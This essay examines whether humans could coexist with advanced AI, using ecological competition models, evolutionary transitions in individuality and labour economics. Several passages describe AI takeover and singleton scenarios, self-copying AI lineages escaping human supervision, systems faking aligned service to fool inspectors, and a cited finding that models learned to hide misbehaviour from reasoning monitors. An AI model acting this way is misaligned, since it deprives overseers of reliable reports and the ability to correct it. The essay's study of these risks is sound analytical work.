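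Livestock survived because people wanted them. The census put them at about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, against 0.007 billion for all wild mammals, including whales. Cattle, pigs and other farm mammals therefore outweigh wild mammals about 14 to 1, although they are not especially intelligent and could not defeat people in a conflict. Cattle are among the fittest large animals on Earth in the evolutionary sense of leaving copies of their genes. But people decide where cattle live, whether they breed and when they die, and few people would want humanity to succeed in that way.

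This record partly supports the claim that intelligence wins. Humans have driven many species extinct, and no species has resisted human expansion by being cleverer than humans. But the animals that lost were also large, slow to breed, in need of a lot of land, and either good to eat or inconvenient to have nearby. Ants are doing well despite being less intelligent than mammoths were. Humans share the first three traits of the animals that lost, and resemble them more than the survivors in most respects except intelligence. That would be worrying if AI systems took away humans' advantage in intelligence.

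Much of this history is also not strictly competition. Moa hunters killed moa for food and did not compete with them for leaves. Even textbook cases of competitive exclusion are open to doubt. *Competitive exclusion, coexistence and community structure* reviews three, including the replacement of red squirrels by grey ones, and concludes that exclusion is an unlikely explanation for each. Grey squirrels carry a virus that is deadly to red ones, which would give them an advantage unrelated to competition for food. Simha et al. (2022) argue that the exclusion principle has led ecologists to look for mechanisms of exclusion, although nature contains far more diversity than the principle seems to allow. Many species of plankton, for instance, share the same water and few nutrients. *Phytoplankton Succession in Recurrently Fluctuating Environments* offers one explanation. When the supply of nutrients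 keeps changing, each species is the best competitor for a while, and none has time to eliminate the others.

### What is different about intelligence

A thick coat helps an animal in the cold but hinders it in the heat, while intelligence is useful in both because it lets an animal change the conditions it competes under. Polar bears needed many generations to adapt to the Arctic, whereas people moved there with sewn clothes, boats and harpoons, and their bodies changed very little. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore called this way of living the *cognitive niche*, in which people use reasoning and learning from others to work out how to get food faster than their prey can evolve defences.

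Intelligence can change every number in Tilman's formula. Better tools for finding a scarce resource lower *K*, medicine lowers *m*, and faster production raises µ. Intelligence can also provide a substitute when a resource runs out. Early in the twentieth century, chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, and by common estimates this now feeds about half of humanity. An exclusion model with fixed needs for each competitor leaves out such changes.

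The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so a clever animal has to find more food than a dull one of the same size. That is probably one reason few lineages have evolved large brains. Individual intelligence was also not enough to make humans successful. Neanderthals had brains as large as those of modern people, but they disappeared as a separate population about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans were rare for most of their history, and their numbers grew quickly only after they had farming, writing and trade. The ability to store knowledge and cooperate in large groups may have mattered as much as individual intelligence in giving people control of the planet.

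AI systems might be unusually strong competitors, since one system can pass everything it has learned to a million copies. Bacteria multiply quickly but cannot plan, while humans plan well but take about twenty years to raise a child. Software could escape this trade-off, which has limited living things, if it could plan like a person and copy itself as quickly as a bacterium. This is a stronger reason than intelligence alone to expect a contest with AI to go badly for humans.

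The ability to change niches could work for humans or against them. AI systems that ran on solar power in deserts or in space would overlap little with people, and the Lotka-Volterra condition would be easy to meet. But intelligence also let humans expand into other species' niches. When farmers ploughed up the North American prairie, they took over land that had supported tens of millions of bison. AI companies are now trying hard to build systems that can do the same work as people, which increases the overlap.

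### One winner or many kinds

Page's phrase assumes there will be "many kinds of intelligence", but competitive exclusion suggests the opposite. Hardin thought unrestrained competition between businesses would leave one victor, which would then use its monopoly power to extend itself. According to Cui and colleagues, the number of species that can stably coexist is at most the number of resources they compete for. Algae need nitrogen, phosphorus and light and cannot swap one for another, whereas competitors in a market can use money to exchange energy, chips and land. If AI systems competed only for money, there would in effect be one resource, and the principle would predict one survivor.

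In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a different reason to expect a single winner. He thinks the first project to build an AI far more capable than humans might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world. The result could be a *singleton*, a world with one decision-making body at the top. That body might be an AI system, a government or a coalition whose members act together.

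Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capabilities double every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable, and if they double every week, about 67 million times. Bostrom therefore thinks one project would probably win if AI went from human-level to vastly superhuman within days or weeks. If this took decades, many projects could keep up, and if it took months or years, either could happen.

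Past technological leads did not produce a world ruler. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom replies that its government was divided, cautious and unsure of success, and that an AI with a single goal might have none of these inhibitions. This is a fair point about the AI's motives, but even a system 64 times as good at research would need factories, soldiers or willing humans to control the world, and it would take time to acquire them while others were watching.

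The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that there will be many rivals. He thinks AI progress comes from many small improvements by different teams, who sell them, publish them or lose them to imitators, so no single project can outpace everyone else. Recent experience mostly supports him, since several companies train comparable models and copy one another's successful ideas. Their products also serve different needs. A hospital may pay for the most accurate model, while a firm that sorts millions of emails may want the cheapest. Changing demand may keep both kinds of developer in business, much as changing nutrients help many species of plankton coexist. But this evidence comes from a period in which humans do much of the research. If AI systems did nearly all of it, the leader's improvements might come too fast for anyone to copy.

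A single dominant system would make humanity's future depend almost entirely on that system's goals. Without rivals, it would be under no pressure to use every resource as efficiently as possible, so it could leave humans a great deal while giving up little. But if it didn't care about their welfare, nobody else would be strong enough to help them. Competition between many systems would reduce this risk, which was the reasoning behind Musk and Altman's original plan for OpenAI. Humans might ally with some systems against others, or benefit because rivals deterred each system from taking too much.

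However, a population that can survive alongside any one rival may die out when it faces several. Suppose populations A and C do not compete with each other, but each harms population B 70 per cent as much as B harms itself, and all three would grow equally fast if left alone. B can live with A or with C. If both are present at full strength, their combined effect on B is 140 per cent of its growth rate, and it dies out. Barabás, Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2016), in *The effect of intra- and interspecific competition on coexistence in multispecies communities*, show that such cases are possible and that adding species generally makes coexistence harder. In their model, with competition coefficients drawn at random, each of 12 species has to limit itself about five times as strongly as the average rival limits it for all of them to coexist. With 300 species, the figure is about 21 times.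 Humans could therefore be able to coexist with any one kind of AI but not with all of them at once.

Whaling shows how rivalry can harm a third party. In the twentieth century, several nations hunted blue whales in the Antarctic and reduced them from more than 200,000 to a few hundred. Each fleet knew that another would probably kill any whale it spared. The whales began to recover only after the International Whaling Commission banned the hunt in 1966 and the last illegal hunters stopped some years later. Humans caught between competing AI systems would also need the competitors to agree on limits and keep to them. Unlike the whales, humans could bargain for those limits, at least while they had something the AI systems wanted.

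## When two populations come to depend on each other, and when they fuse

AI systems currently need humans, because none can yet build its own chips or power stations. The English novelist Samuel Butler expected a similar dependence in *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 newspaper essay predicting that machines would come to rule people as people rule horses and dogs. He supposed that machines would "treat us kindly", since they would depend on humans as much as humans depend on animals. He nevertheless ended by urging readers to destroy every machine while they still could.

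The comparison with animals supports less than it seems to. A population that depends on another has a reason to keep it from dying out, but how it treats that population varies with what it needs from it, as the fate of livestock shows.

Biologists call a relationship in which two populations benefit each other a *mutualism*. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, α₁₂ and α₂₁ are negative for a mutualism, so each population speeds up the other's growth. Many plants feed sugar to fungi in their roots and receive phosphorus in return. When farmers add phosphate fertiliser, the plants usually support fewer fungi, because they can get phosphorus without giving up sugar. Machines might likewise one day get from other sources what they now get from people, which is a difficulty for Butler's conjecture. The conjecture also leaves out competition among the machines, each of which could benefit from human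 help while leaving other machines to treat people kindly.

### Why an AI lineage might gain by helping people

Lo and Zhao (2026) examine Butler's conjecture with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In the model, an AI lineage consists of many copies that share weights and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a self-directed copy spends everything it earns on making more copies, while an aligned copy gives up part of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. "Aligned" here describes only a copy's behavior, not its goals.

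Helping people in general gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals. Suppose one lineage makes people healthier and richer, and they build more data centres as a result. Every lineage can use the new data centres, but only the helpful one spent resources on helping, so it loses ground. Natural selection favours helping only if people treat helpful copies better than the others.

People might reward aligned behaviour when they decide which AI copies to repair. A software fault, an energy shortage or a mass shutdown could hit every copy in a lineage at once, and many would need human help to restart. If people mainly restore the copies that have served them well, aligned behaviour protects a lineage from near-extinction after a failure, though it slows the lineage's growth somewhat in normal times.

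This example uses invented numbers, not Lo and Zhao's, to show how the insurance helps. The number of aligned copies never changes. The number of self-directed copies doubles in a normal period and falls by 90% after a failure, which happens in one period out of five.

| Share of aligned behaviour | Growth in a normal period | Growth after a failure | Size after four normal periods and one failure |
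|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 31 per cent | × 1.69 | × 0.38 | 3.1 |
| All | × 1 | × 1 | 1.0 |

The mixed lineage ends up largest, although purely self-directed copies have a higher average growth factor (1.62 against 1.43). Growth compounds, and losing 90 per cent of the copies once cancels more than three doublings. If a share *f* of the behaviour is aligned, long-run growth per period is

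0.8 ln(2 − *f*) + 0.2 ln(0.1 + 0.9*f*)

which is highest when *f* is about 0.31.

If self-directed copies can recover by themselves and keep 80 per cent of their number through a failure instead of 10 per cent, the best share of aligned behaviour is zero. Over the same five periods, a fully self-directed lineage grows to 12.8 times its original size, while a mixture with 31 per cent aligned behaviour reaches only 7.0 times. Aligned behaviour stops improving growth once self-directed copies can keep a third of their number through a failure.

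Mixing works only if copies in the same lineage behave differently. If they all did the same thing at the same time, the purely self-directed lineage would win the original contest by 1.6 to 1. Lo and Zhao find that selection in this case favors either full alignment or none. Copies of one model may well behave alike because they share their weights, although different users give them different instructions.

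### How carefully people have to choose

When people offer repairs but no other rewards, the fastest-growing lineage has an aligned share of

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *q*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and 1 if it is more than 1. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each generation and *c* is the fraction of its earnings that an aligned copy gives up. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s*, which must be above one half, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. The last quantity, *q*, is the lineage's own capacity to restore its copies, divided by the human capacity to do so.

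Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and aligned copies give up 10 per cent of their earnings. If people always choose correctly and the lineage can't repair itself, the best share of aligned copies is 20 per cent. If people choose correctly 95 per cent of the time, the best share is about 15 per cent, and if they choose correctly less than about 85.5 per cent of the time, it is zero. Once the lineage can do about a fifth as much repair work as humans, the best share is zero however carefully people choose.

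Rewards in normal times have a stronger effect. Lo and Zhao show that full alignment wins if the extra reward for aligned copies covers the cost of alignment. With the numbers above and 95 per cent accuracy, a reward of about 11 per cent of a copy's ordinary earnings would be enough, even if failures were extremely rare. Customers already do something similar when they pay for AI systems that serve them well, though those systems may still harm other people.

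### How the advantage can disappear

A lineage can reduce its need for humans by investing in its own repairs. Selection switches from favouring aligned behaviour to favouring self-repair when a unit of earnings restores more copies if spent on the lineage's own equipment than on earning human goodwill. The switch is abrupt, so a small improvement in technology could eliminate aligned behaviour altogether.

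AI can also become less dependent on people by multiplying. If people can repair only a fixed number of copies and the AI population grows tenfold, each copy gets on average a tenth as much help, and *q* rises tenfold. Lo and Zhao prove that aligned behaviour eventually disappears for good if the AI population could keep growing without any human help. This applies to help that has to be divided, such as replacement chips. A software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one, and Lo and Zhao use a different version of the model for that kind of help.

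People may also stop checking which systems behave well, because those who never check still enjoy the benefits. Economists call such benefits public goods, and people tend to provide too little of them. In the model, when the benefits are fully shared, careful people leave fewer descendants than careless ones, so checking dies out and aligned behaviour dies out with it. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. In the example with 2 per cent failures and 10 per cent costs, more than 71 per cent of people would have to check, without ever making a mistake, before any aligned behaviour was worthwhile.

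Treating careful checking as a trait that parents pass on is odd, because companies and governments make most decisions about it and can change their policies within a year. Governments can also make everyone pay for inspections through taxes. But the free-rider problem still applies to both. A company that audits its AI systems bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to competitors that skipped the audit.

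People might instead control the copying directly, as in the breeder scenario, and limit the copies of any system they judge self-directed. Lo and Zhao give an example in which real service reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping human supervision by 20 per cent, and inspectors judge one system in ten wrongly. Real service does best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of the offspring of systems that inspectors condemn. If the penalty is weaker, systems do better by ignoring the inspectors. If it is stronger, honest systems lose so many offspring to inspectors' mistakes that faking works better. As evidence of this danger, Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers punished AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it.

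Control would also have to last. If it ended and people then treated all systems alike, aligned lineages could lose ground quickly. For example, if aligned behaviour lowers the growth factor for each AI generation by 5 per cent, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed lineages falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in that time.

### Why some alignment may not be enough

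Even when selection favours some aligned behaviour, humans may still decline. In the model, aligned activity speeds up human population growth, self-directed activity slows it, and both effects become stronger as AI copies become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to this influence, humans keep growing in the long run only if the aligned share is above

harm / (harm + benefit)

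where harm is the effect of one unit of self-directed activity and benefit is the effect of one unit of aligned activity. When they are equally strong, more than half of AI behaviour has to be aligned. When the harm is half as strong as the benefit, the threshold is a third. Repairs alone produced at most 20 per cent in the example above, which falls short in both cases. If the AI population can also outgrow humans without their help, the human population falls to zero.

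The result changes if AI cannot restore itself at all. A shrinking human population then repairs fewer machines, the next failures reduce the AI population, and humans recover. Lo and Zhao show that AI cannot drive the human population to zero under these conditions, even if the aligned share is too low for steady human growth. This is the best support they find for Butler. The protection is limited because their equations allow fractions of a person, and a real population could die out at the bottom of such a cycle.

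When AI is partly self-reliant, luck can decide the outcome. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated histories with the same starting point, the aligned share passed the safe threshold within ten human generations. The two histories shown in detail differ only in which failures occurred. In one, AI had five failures in the first human generation, which held its numbers down while the human population grew and became a more valuable source of help. In the other, AI had only one failure and became too numerous too soon, and the human population declined towards zero.

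### What the model proves and what it assumes

These results depend heavily on some of the model's assumptions, most importantly that self-directed activity harms people. The copies in the model earn their resources partly from revenue, and a system usually earns revenue by selling something that people want. A copy that spends all its profits on expansion could therefore still benefit its customers, as many growing companies do. Lo and Zhao do not derive the harm from any account of how AI systems earn money or use land, so the model shows what would happen to humans if the harm existed, but not that it would exist.

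Nobody has good estimates of the other quantities either, including how often failures would wipe out every copy that people did not repair. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose themselves, and assumed that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough aligned behaviour for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them. When they made four of the ranges more favourable, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent. The result depends heavily on the chosen ranges, and they warn that neither figure is a probability.

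The model also usually assumes that AI behaviour adjusts to its best share immediately. In simulations without that assumption, the adjustment typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, which is at least three centuries. Developers would have redesigned the systems many times by then. The reasoning about incentives still holds despite these doubts. Competition will favour kindness to humans only if AI systems depend on them, people direct their help to the systems that benefit them, and the systems cannot easily replace that help.

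### How a bacterium became part of a cell

Partners in a mutualism still reproduce separately, so either can leave for a better arrangement. Partners can instead come to reproduce together, as happened after a bacterium began to live inside another microbe, an archaeon, roughly two billion years ago. Biologists disagree about whether the archaeon swallowed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded. Over many generations, the bacterium lost most of its genes, and many of the others moved into the host's DNA. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, while free-living bacteria commonly have thousands. The cell's nucleus holds the instructions for nearly all the proteins mitochondria need, so they can no longer live alone.

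This was an *evolutionary transition in individuality*, in which formerly independent units become parts of one unit that reproduces and is selected as a whole. A clownfish and the sea anemone that shelters it have not made such a transition, because a young clownfish has to find an anemone of its own. When a human cell divides, both new cells receive mitochondria from the old one and resemble it. Cells whose parts work well together also leave more descendants, so selection can act on the whole cell. A mitochondrion that badly harms its cell usually harms its own chances of being passed on.

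Natural selection may still favour parts that harm the whole. In yeast, some defective mitochondria copy themselves faster than healthy ones, although they cannot produce energy normally. Cancer cells likewise multiply in ways that harm the body. A composite stays together only if selection among wholes is strong enough to restrain selection among parts.

### Could people and AI reproduce as one?

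The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that people and AI could meet these conditions fairly soon. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, begins with what he calls ecological scaffolding, in which outside circumstances make a group reproduce as a unit before its members have evolved a way to do so. He reports an experiment in which researchers put mixtures of two strains of bacteria, one red and one green, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the mixtures and used samples from each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose at random which mixtures to keep, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an even balance, both colours survived, because selection among the mixtures outweighed selection among the cells.

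For people, the equivalent would be a law that gave every child an AI device loaded with a copy of what the parents' device had learned. Families would differ in their people and their AI, children would inherit both, and families with some combinations would have more children than others. Rainey thinks people and AI would then depend on each other more and more, until the law was no longer necessary. He suggests it would work best if children inherited the AI from only one parent, as they do mitochondria, because copies from two parents might compete inside the same child. He also worries that a state or a religious group could alter the inherited algorithms to serve its own interests.

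Parents can also hand down a hammer, and Rainey considers the objection that AI is just another tool. He answers that an AI system learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two can adapt to each other much faster. This difference is real, but it creates a problem for his proposal, because a system that learns quickly will not stay the same as the one the parents handed down. A company might replace the model dozens of times between a child's birth and the birth of that child's own children, so what the AI had become by then would depend mainly on the company.

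Whether AI and humans fuse depends heavily on how AI spreads. A mitochondrion passes almost entirely from parent to offspring, so it prospers only if its host has descendants. A commercial AI model spreads from a company to its customers, and their having children does not help it spread. If heavy chatbot users have fewer children, the chatbot can still spread. Rainey's law would have to stop AI from spreading between families, or at least make such spread much less important than inheritance. Selection would also be very slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in ten weeks, with half of the mixtures leaving no offspring each time. Thirty-five human generations take about a thousand years, and no acceptable policy would eliminate half of all families in each generation.

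In a short opinion piece, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg imagine a different arrangement, in which an AI system spread throughout the world does not copy itself but learns from people, advises them and coordinates what they do. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a division of labour in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI acts as the centre for information. It lists signs that the process has begun, including AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers. These signs show that AI affects people's lives, and perhaps how many children they have, but not that people and AI reproduce together. A single worldwide system would also have no rivals and no offspring, so selection could not favour one system over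 another.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts much of this. He now separates three possibilities:

- AI that persists and influences human evolution without reproducing;
- AI lineages that copy themselves and form partnerships with humans;
- AI that children inherit from their parents, as in his proposal of 2023.

Rainey places today's language models in the first group and says they remain largely outside full evolutionary individuality as long as the human-AI composite does not reproduce. The other two groups could meet the conditions. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within the lineage, as AI does because humans made it, whereas the ancestor of mitochondria came from a separate lineage. This origin does not guarantee cooperation. Rainey points to cancers that have escaped the animal they began in, including one that still spreads among dogs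 as a separate population and harms its hosts.

His most plausible example involves businesses. Companies vary and compete but do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. If a company stored its routines, training and decision methods in an AI system, its owners could copy the system, hire new staff and start a similar company elsewhere. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that spread best. Restaurant chains already do something like this with manuals, so this would be a modest extension. But the new company would inherit the AI and recruit its staff. Nothing in the arrangement would make the company's success depend on its workers having children, or on keeping workers at all once machines could do their jobs. Such companies might evolve as wholes without humans being a permanent part of them.

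### What the parts lose

In every known transition, the parts gave up some independence. Most cells in a human body will never have descendants outside it, and genes on a chromosome cannot copy themselves independently. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg says a similar change for humans would not necessarily be threatening, because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. This is a reason to expect the whole to do well, but it is little evidence that the parts would be glad to belong to it.

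Rainey is more worried. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondria, which supply its energy. He warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. The bacterium did extremely well in terms of fitness, since its descendants live in nearly every animal, plant and fungus. Cattle have been successful in the same sense. A mitochondrion presumably has no experiences, so being subordinate doesn't harm it, but a person who had to follow an AI system's decisions about work, marriage and children would lose a great deal.

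Fusion does not always last. In 2016 biologists described *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, that has no mitochondria. Its ancestors had them for perhaps two billion years, but it no longer needs them. It lives where there is little oxygen, gets its energy in another way, and acquired bacterial genes that do the mitochondria's other essential job. If the bottleneck objection is right, humans in merged systems would become unnecessary in a similar way, and much sooner.

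### Whether present reliance meets the conditions

Present human-AI combinations clearly vary, since people use different systems in different ways, but they hardly meet the other conditions. Children sometimes inherit a parent's phone, apps or subscriptions, which Rainey counts as a weak form of heredity, but they soon replace them. No combination of a person and an AI produces offspring as a unit, and hardly anyone's number of descendants depends on how well the person and the AI fit together. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey does not predict that a transition will happen and only sets out how to recognise one.

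People could still merge with AI in the sense that most advocates mean. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, separates the question of whether humans and AI evolve as a unit from whether they think as one. He distinguishes five levels of integration, from using a tool to sharing memories that both partners maintain, revise and use for many purposes. He thinks that using AI to organise and retrieve information is already common, but that the strongest level has not been established. A navigation system, for example, can become indispensable to a driver without becoming part of the driver's mind.

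Shared thinking and shared reproduction could each happen without the other. A woman with an excellent brain implant might think as one with an AI, but her children would be born without the implant. Under Rainey's law, a family and its AI could evolve together for centuries while every member used it only as an adviser. Kurzweil, Altman and Musk are mostly talking about shared thinking. The biological protection that mitochondria have comes from shared reproduction, which none of the technologies these three propose would provide by itself.

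## Whether humans could keep an income and property in an economy run by AIs

People who neither fuse with AI nor think as one with it could still trade with it. Ecologists' models of exclusion leave out trade because animals such as flour beetles don't trade. People compete mostly by buying and selling, and those who lose a sale usually survive. But they need either property or something to sell, which for most people is their work. Advanced AI could change the value of both.

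### Comparative advantage

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The reason is *comparative advantage*, the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than a trading partner. The opportunity cost of making something is what the producer gives up to make it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent machines would kill everyone, explains comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Both countries want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs,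 Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade helps both because Sylvania, though slower at both jobs, gives up only 1.5 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Freedonia gives up 2.25.

Gains from trade don't guarantee that humans will always be able to earn a living, however capable AI becomes, though some people conclude otherwise. Suppose that Sylvania's people need at least 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to survive a week and can work at most 40 hours. Trade reduces the work they need from 50 hours to 45. Even on the best terms Freedonia would accept, they would need more than 43, so they would starve despite gaining from trade. As Yudkowsky points out, the usual arithmetic is based on the assumption that workers survive whatever they earn.

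### The most that anyone would pay a human

Suppose an AI system costs 2 dollars an hour to run and does an hour of a person's work in six minutes. An employer can then get the work done for 20 cents, so no one needs to pay a human more than 20 cents an hour for it. A ten-hour day would earn the person 2 dollars, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of 3 dollars a day. Comparative advantage still holds, since the person can find work at some wage.

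Many things would be cheaper in such an economy, so 20 cents might buy more than it does now. Medical advice might cost almost nothing. Food might not become as cheap, because farmers need land, water and energy, and the owners of data centres would bid for all three. The limit also applies only to work that an AI can do without a person, so it would not apply where a human-AI team did better than the AI alone.

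Scarce computing power could raise the limit on what people can earn. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a lawyer called Alice who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant 300 dollars to do it because half an hour of her own time is worth 500. AI systems could be in Alice's position. If other customers would pay 500 dollars for an hour of AI time, and an AI needed six minutes for work that takes a person an hour, using the AI would cost 50 dollars and the person could earn up to 50 dollars an hour. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that well-paid human jobs could survive in this way even if AI became better at everything.

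Human wages would depend on a lasting shortage of AI time. If AI time that costs 2 dollars an hour to provide sells for 500, investors will build data centres until the price falls, unless something such as a law or a limit on chip production stops them for decades. Salib and Goldstein add that the shortage must be of something people don't need. People don't need chips to live, so an AI system short of chips would have reason to hire them. They do need energy, so an AI system short of energy would do better to do the work itself. A human body uses about 100 watts day and night, which comes to 300 watt-hours for each hour of an eight-hour working day. A 700-watt chip that did an hour's human work in six minutes would use 70 watt-hours.

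Salib and Goldstein also claim that more capable AI systems would generally gain more from hiring people, because the AI's time would be worth more. That is true only if AI improves faster at other tasks than at the ones people do. If AI became ten times better at everything, an hour of its time might sell for 5,000 dollars, but it would do the person's work in 36 seconds, so the most it would pay the person would still be 50 dollars.

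In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model work as a range of tasks that machines take over in order of complexity. At first wages rise, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If there is a limit to how complex tasks can be, wages later collapse, even before machines can do everything, because too many workers crowd into the few tasks left. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise indefinitely. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Wages then settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, the same limit as in the example above, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Wages might still be decent, but nearly all the gains from growth would go to the owners of computers.

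Humans may keep some jobs longer than others. Salib and Goldstein mention delicate manual work, though they expect AI-controlled machines to catch up at many physical tasks fairly soon. They also mention the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When machines make most goods cheap, services that still need people take up a larger share of spending, much as farming and manufacturing became smaller parts of the economy once they became efficient. This would help human workers as long as customers could pay for those services.

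### The horse comparison

Horses show what can happen to workers when a machine does their job more cheaply. In a 2015 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways and the telegraph spread in the same period and created more work for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. Engines small enough for a cart or a plough then replaced most of the animals, and by 1960 about 3 million were left.

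The horses of 1950 could pull as much as the horses of 1900, and by Ricardo's definition they still had a comparative advantage in something. But a horse eats whether it works or not, and at the peak about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Once a tractor did the work for less than the price of the hay, farmers stopped breeding horses and sold many for slaughter. Yudkowsky uses horses to make his point about Ricardo, and a later forum post, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, explains the argument in more detail.

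The comparison between horses and people is good for wages but much weaker for survival. It shows that the price of labour can fall below the cost of keeping the labourer alive, even after decades of rising demand. But horses owned nothing and could not vote, and their owners decided how many of them there would be. A person whose work became worthless could still live on savings, a pension or the rent from a house. Horses were also used mainly for their muscle. When machines took over heavy work, people moved to jobs that needed thinking, but AI companies are trying to automate thinking as well.

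### What the employment figures show so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides the best-known evidence of harm. It uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and were absent where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. The timing is consistent with AI causing the decline, but higher interest rates from 2022 and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic could explain some of it. Allowing for firm-wide shocks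 deals with part of this problem, though a firm may also cut its junior programmers for reasons that don't affect its other staff.

Other studies found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, and the records ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than during earlier waves of technology. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but they found that young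 people had become about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation. That result was barely statistically significant.

AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to enter a few occupations, but it had not caused mass unemployment by early 2026. Good employment figures today are very weak evidence that human work will keep its value in the long run. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they collapse, and someone who judged the future of horses from their numbers in 1900 would have been optimistic. The losses among the young don't show that human work has begun to lose its value either, since many earlier technologies destroyed entry-level jobs while total employment grew. Better evidence would be how many jobs an AI can do from start to finish without a person and what it costs to run one for as long as the job takes, because the wage limit depends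 on both.

### Living on capital

Robin Hanson accepts that wages could fall below what people need to live on. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy run by uploaded minds, which companies can copy whenever they need more workers. Ordinary people can't compete and have to retire. But they start out owning nearly all the land, buildings and shares, and these become far more valuable as the economy grows. Hanson thinks such an economy might double every month or so, in which case modest savings would soon become a fortune. He recognises that people without savings, insurance or someone to support them would be in serious danger.

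The poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth. For them, Hanson's argument holds only if governments or richer people share what they have, or if everyone receives some capital before wages fall.

It also works only if the machines respect human property. Hanson thinks they would have good reason to, because they would use the same courts, contracts and registers to deal with one another. A machine that supported taking people's shares would make its own shares less safe. Today's workers do not seize the savings of pensioners, who produce little and own a lot. The comparison is encouraging, but workers have parents who are pensioners and expect to become pensioners themselves, whereas AI systems would not expect to become human.

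Human owners would also hold a shrinking share of all wealth, even if nobody took anything from them. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year, and humans start with nine tenths of it and AI systems with one tenth. The AI systems reinvest everything, while the humans spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year. After a century, human wealth has grown more than 860-fold, but the human share has fallen from 90 per cent to about 36 per cent. People in this example are very rich, but if land prices rose as fast as the AI systems' wealth, each person's fortune would buy less and less land.

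According to the *shrinking-minority objection*, a group that owns a lot, produces nothing and has little power may not keep its rights for long. Salib and Goldstein give the example of early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition singled out rich merchants from families that had converted from Judaism and confiscated their property. Lenders lost money when the Inquisition arrested their debtors, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese. Hanson is right that such seizures hurt everyone, but the Inquisition still carried on for generations.

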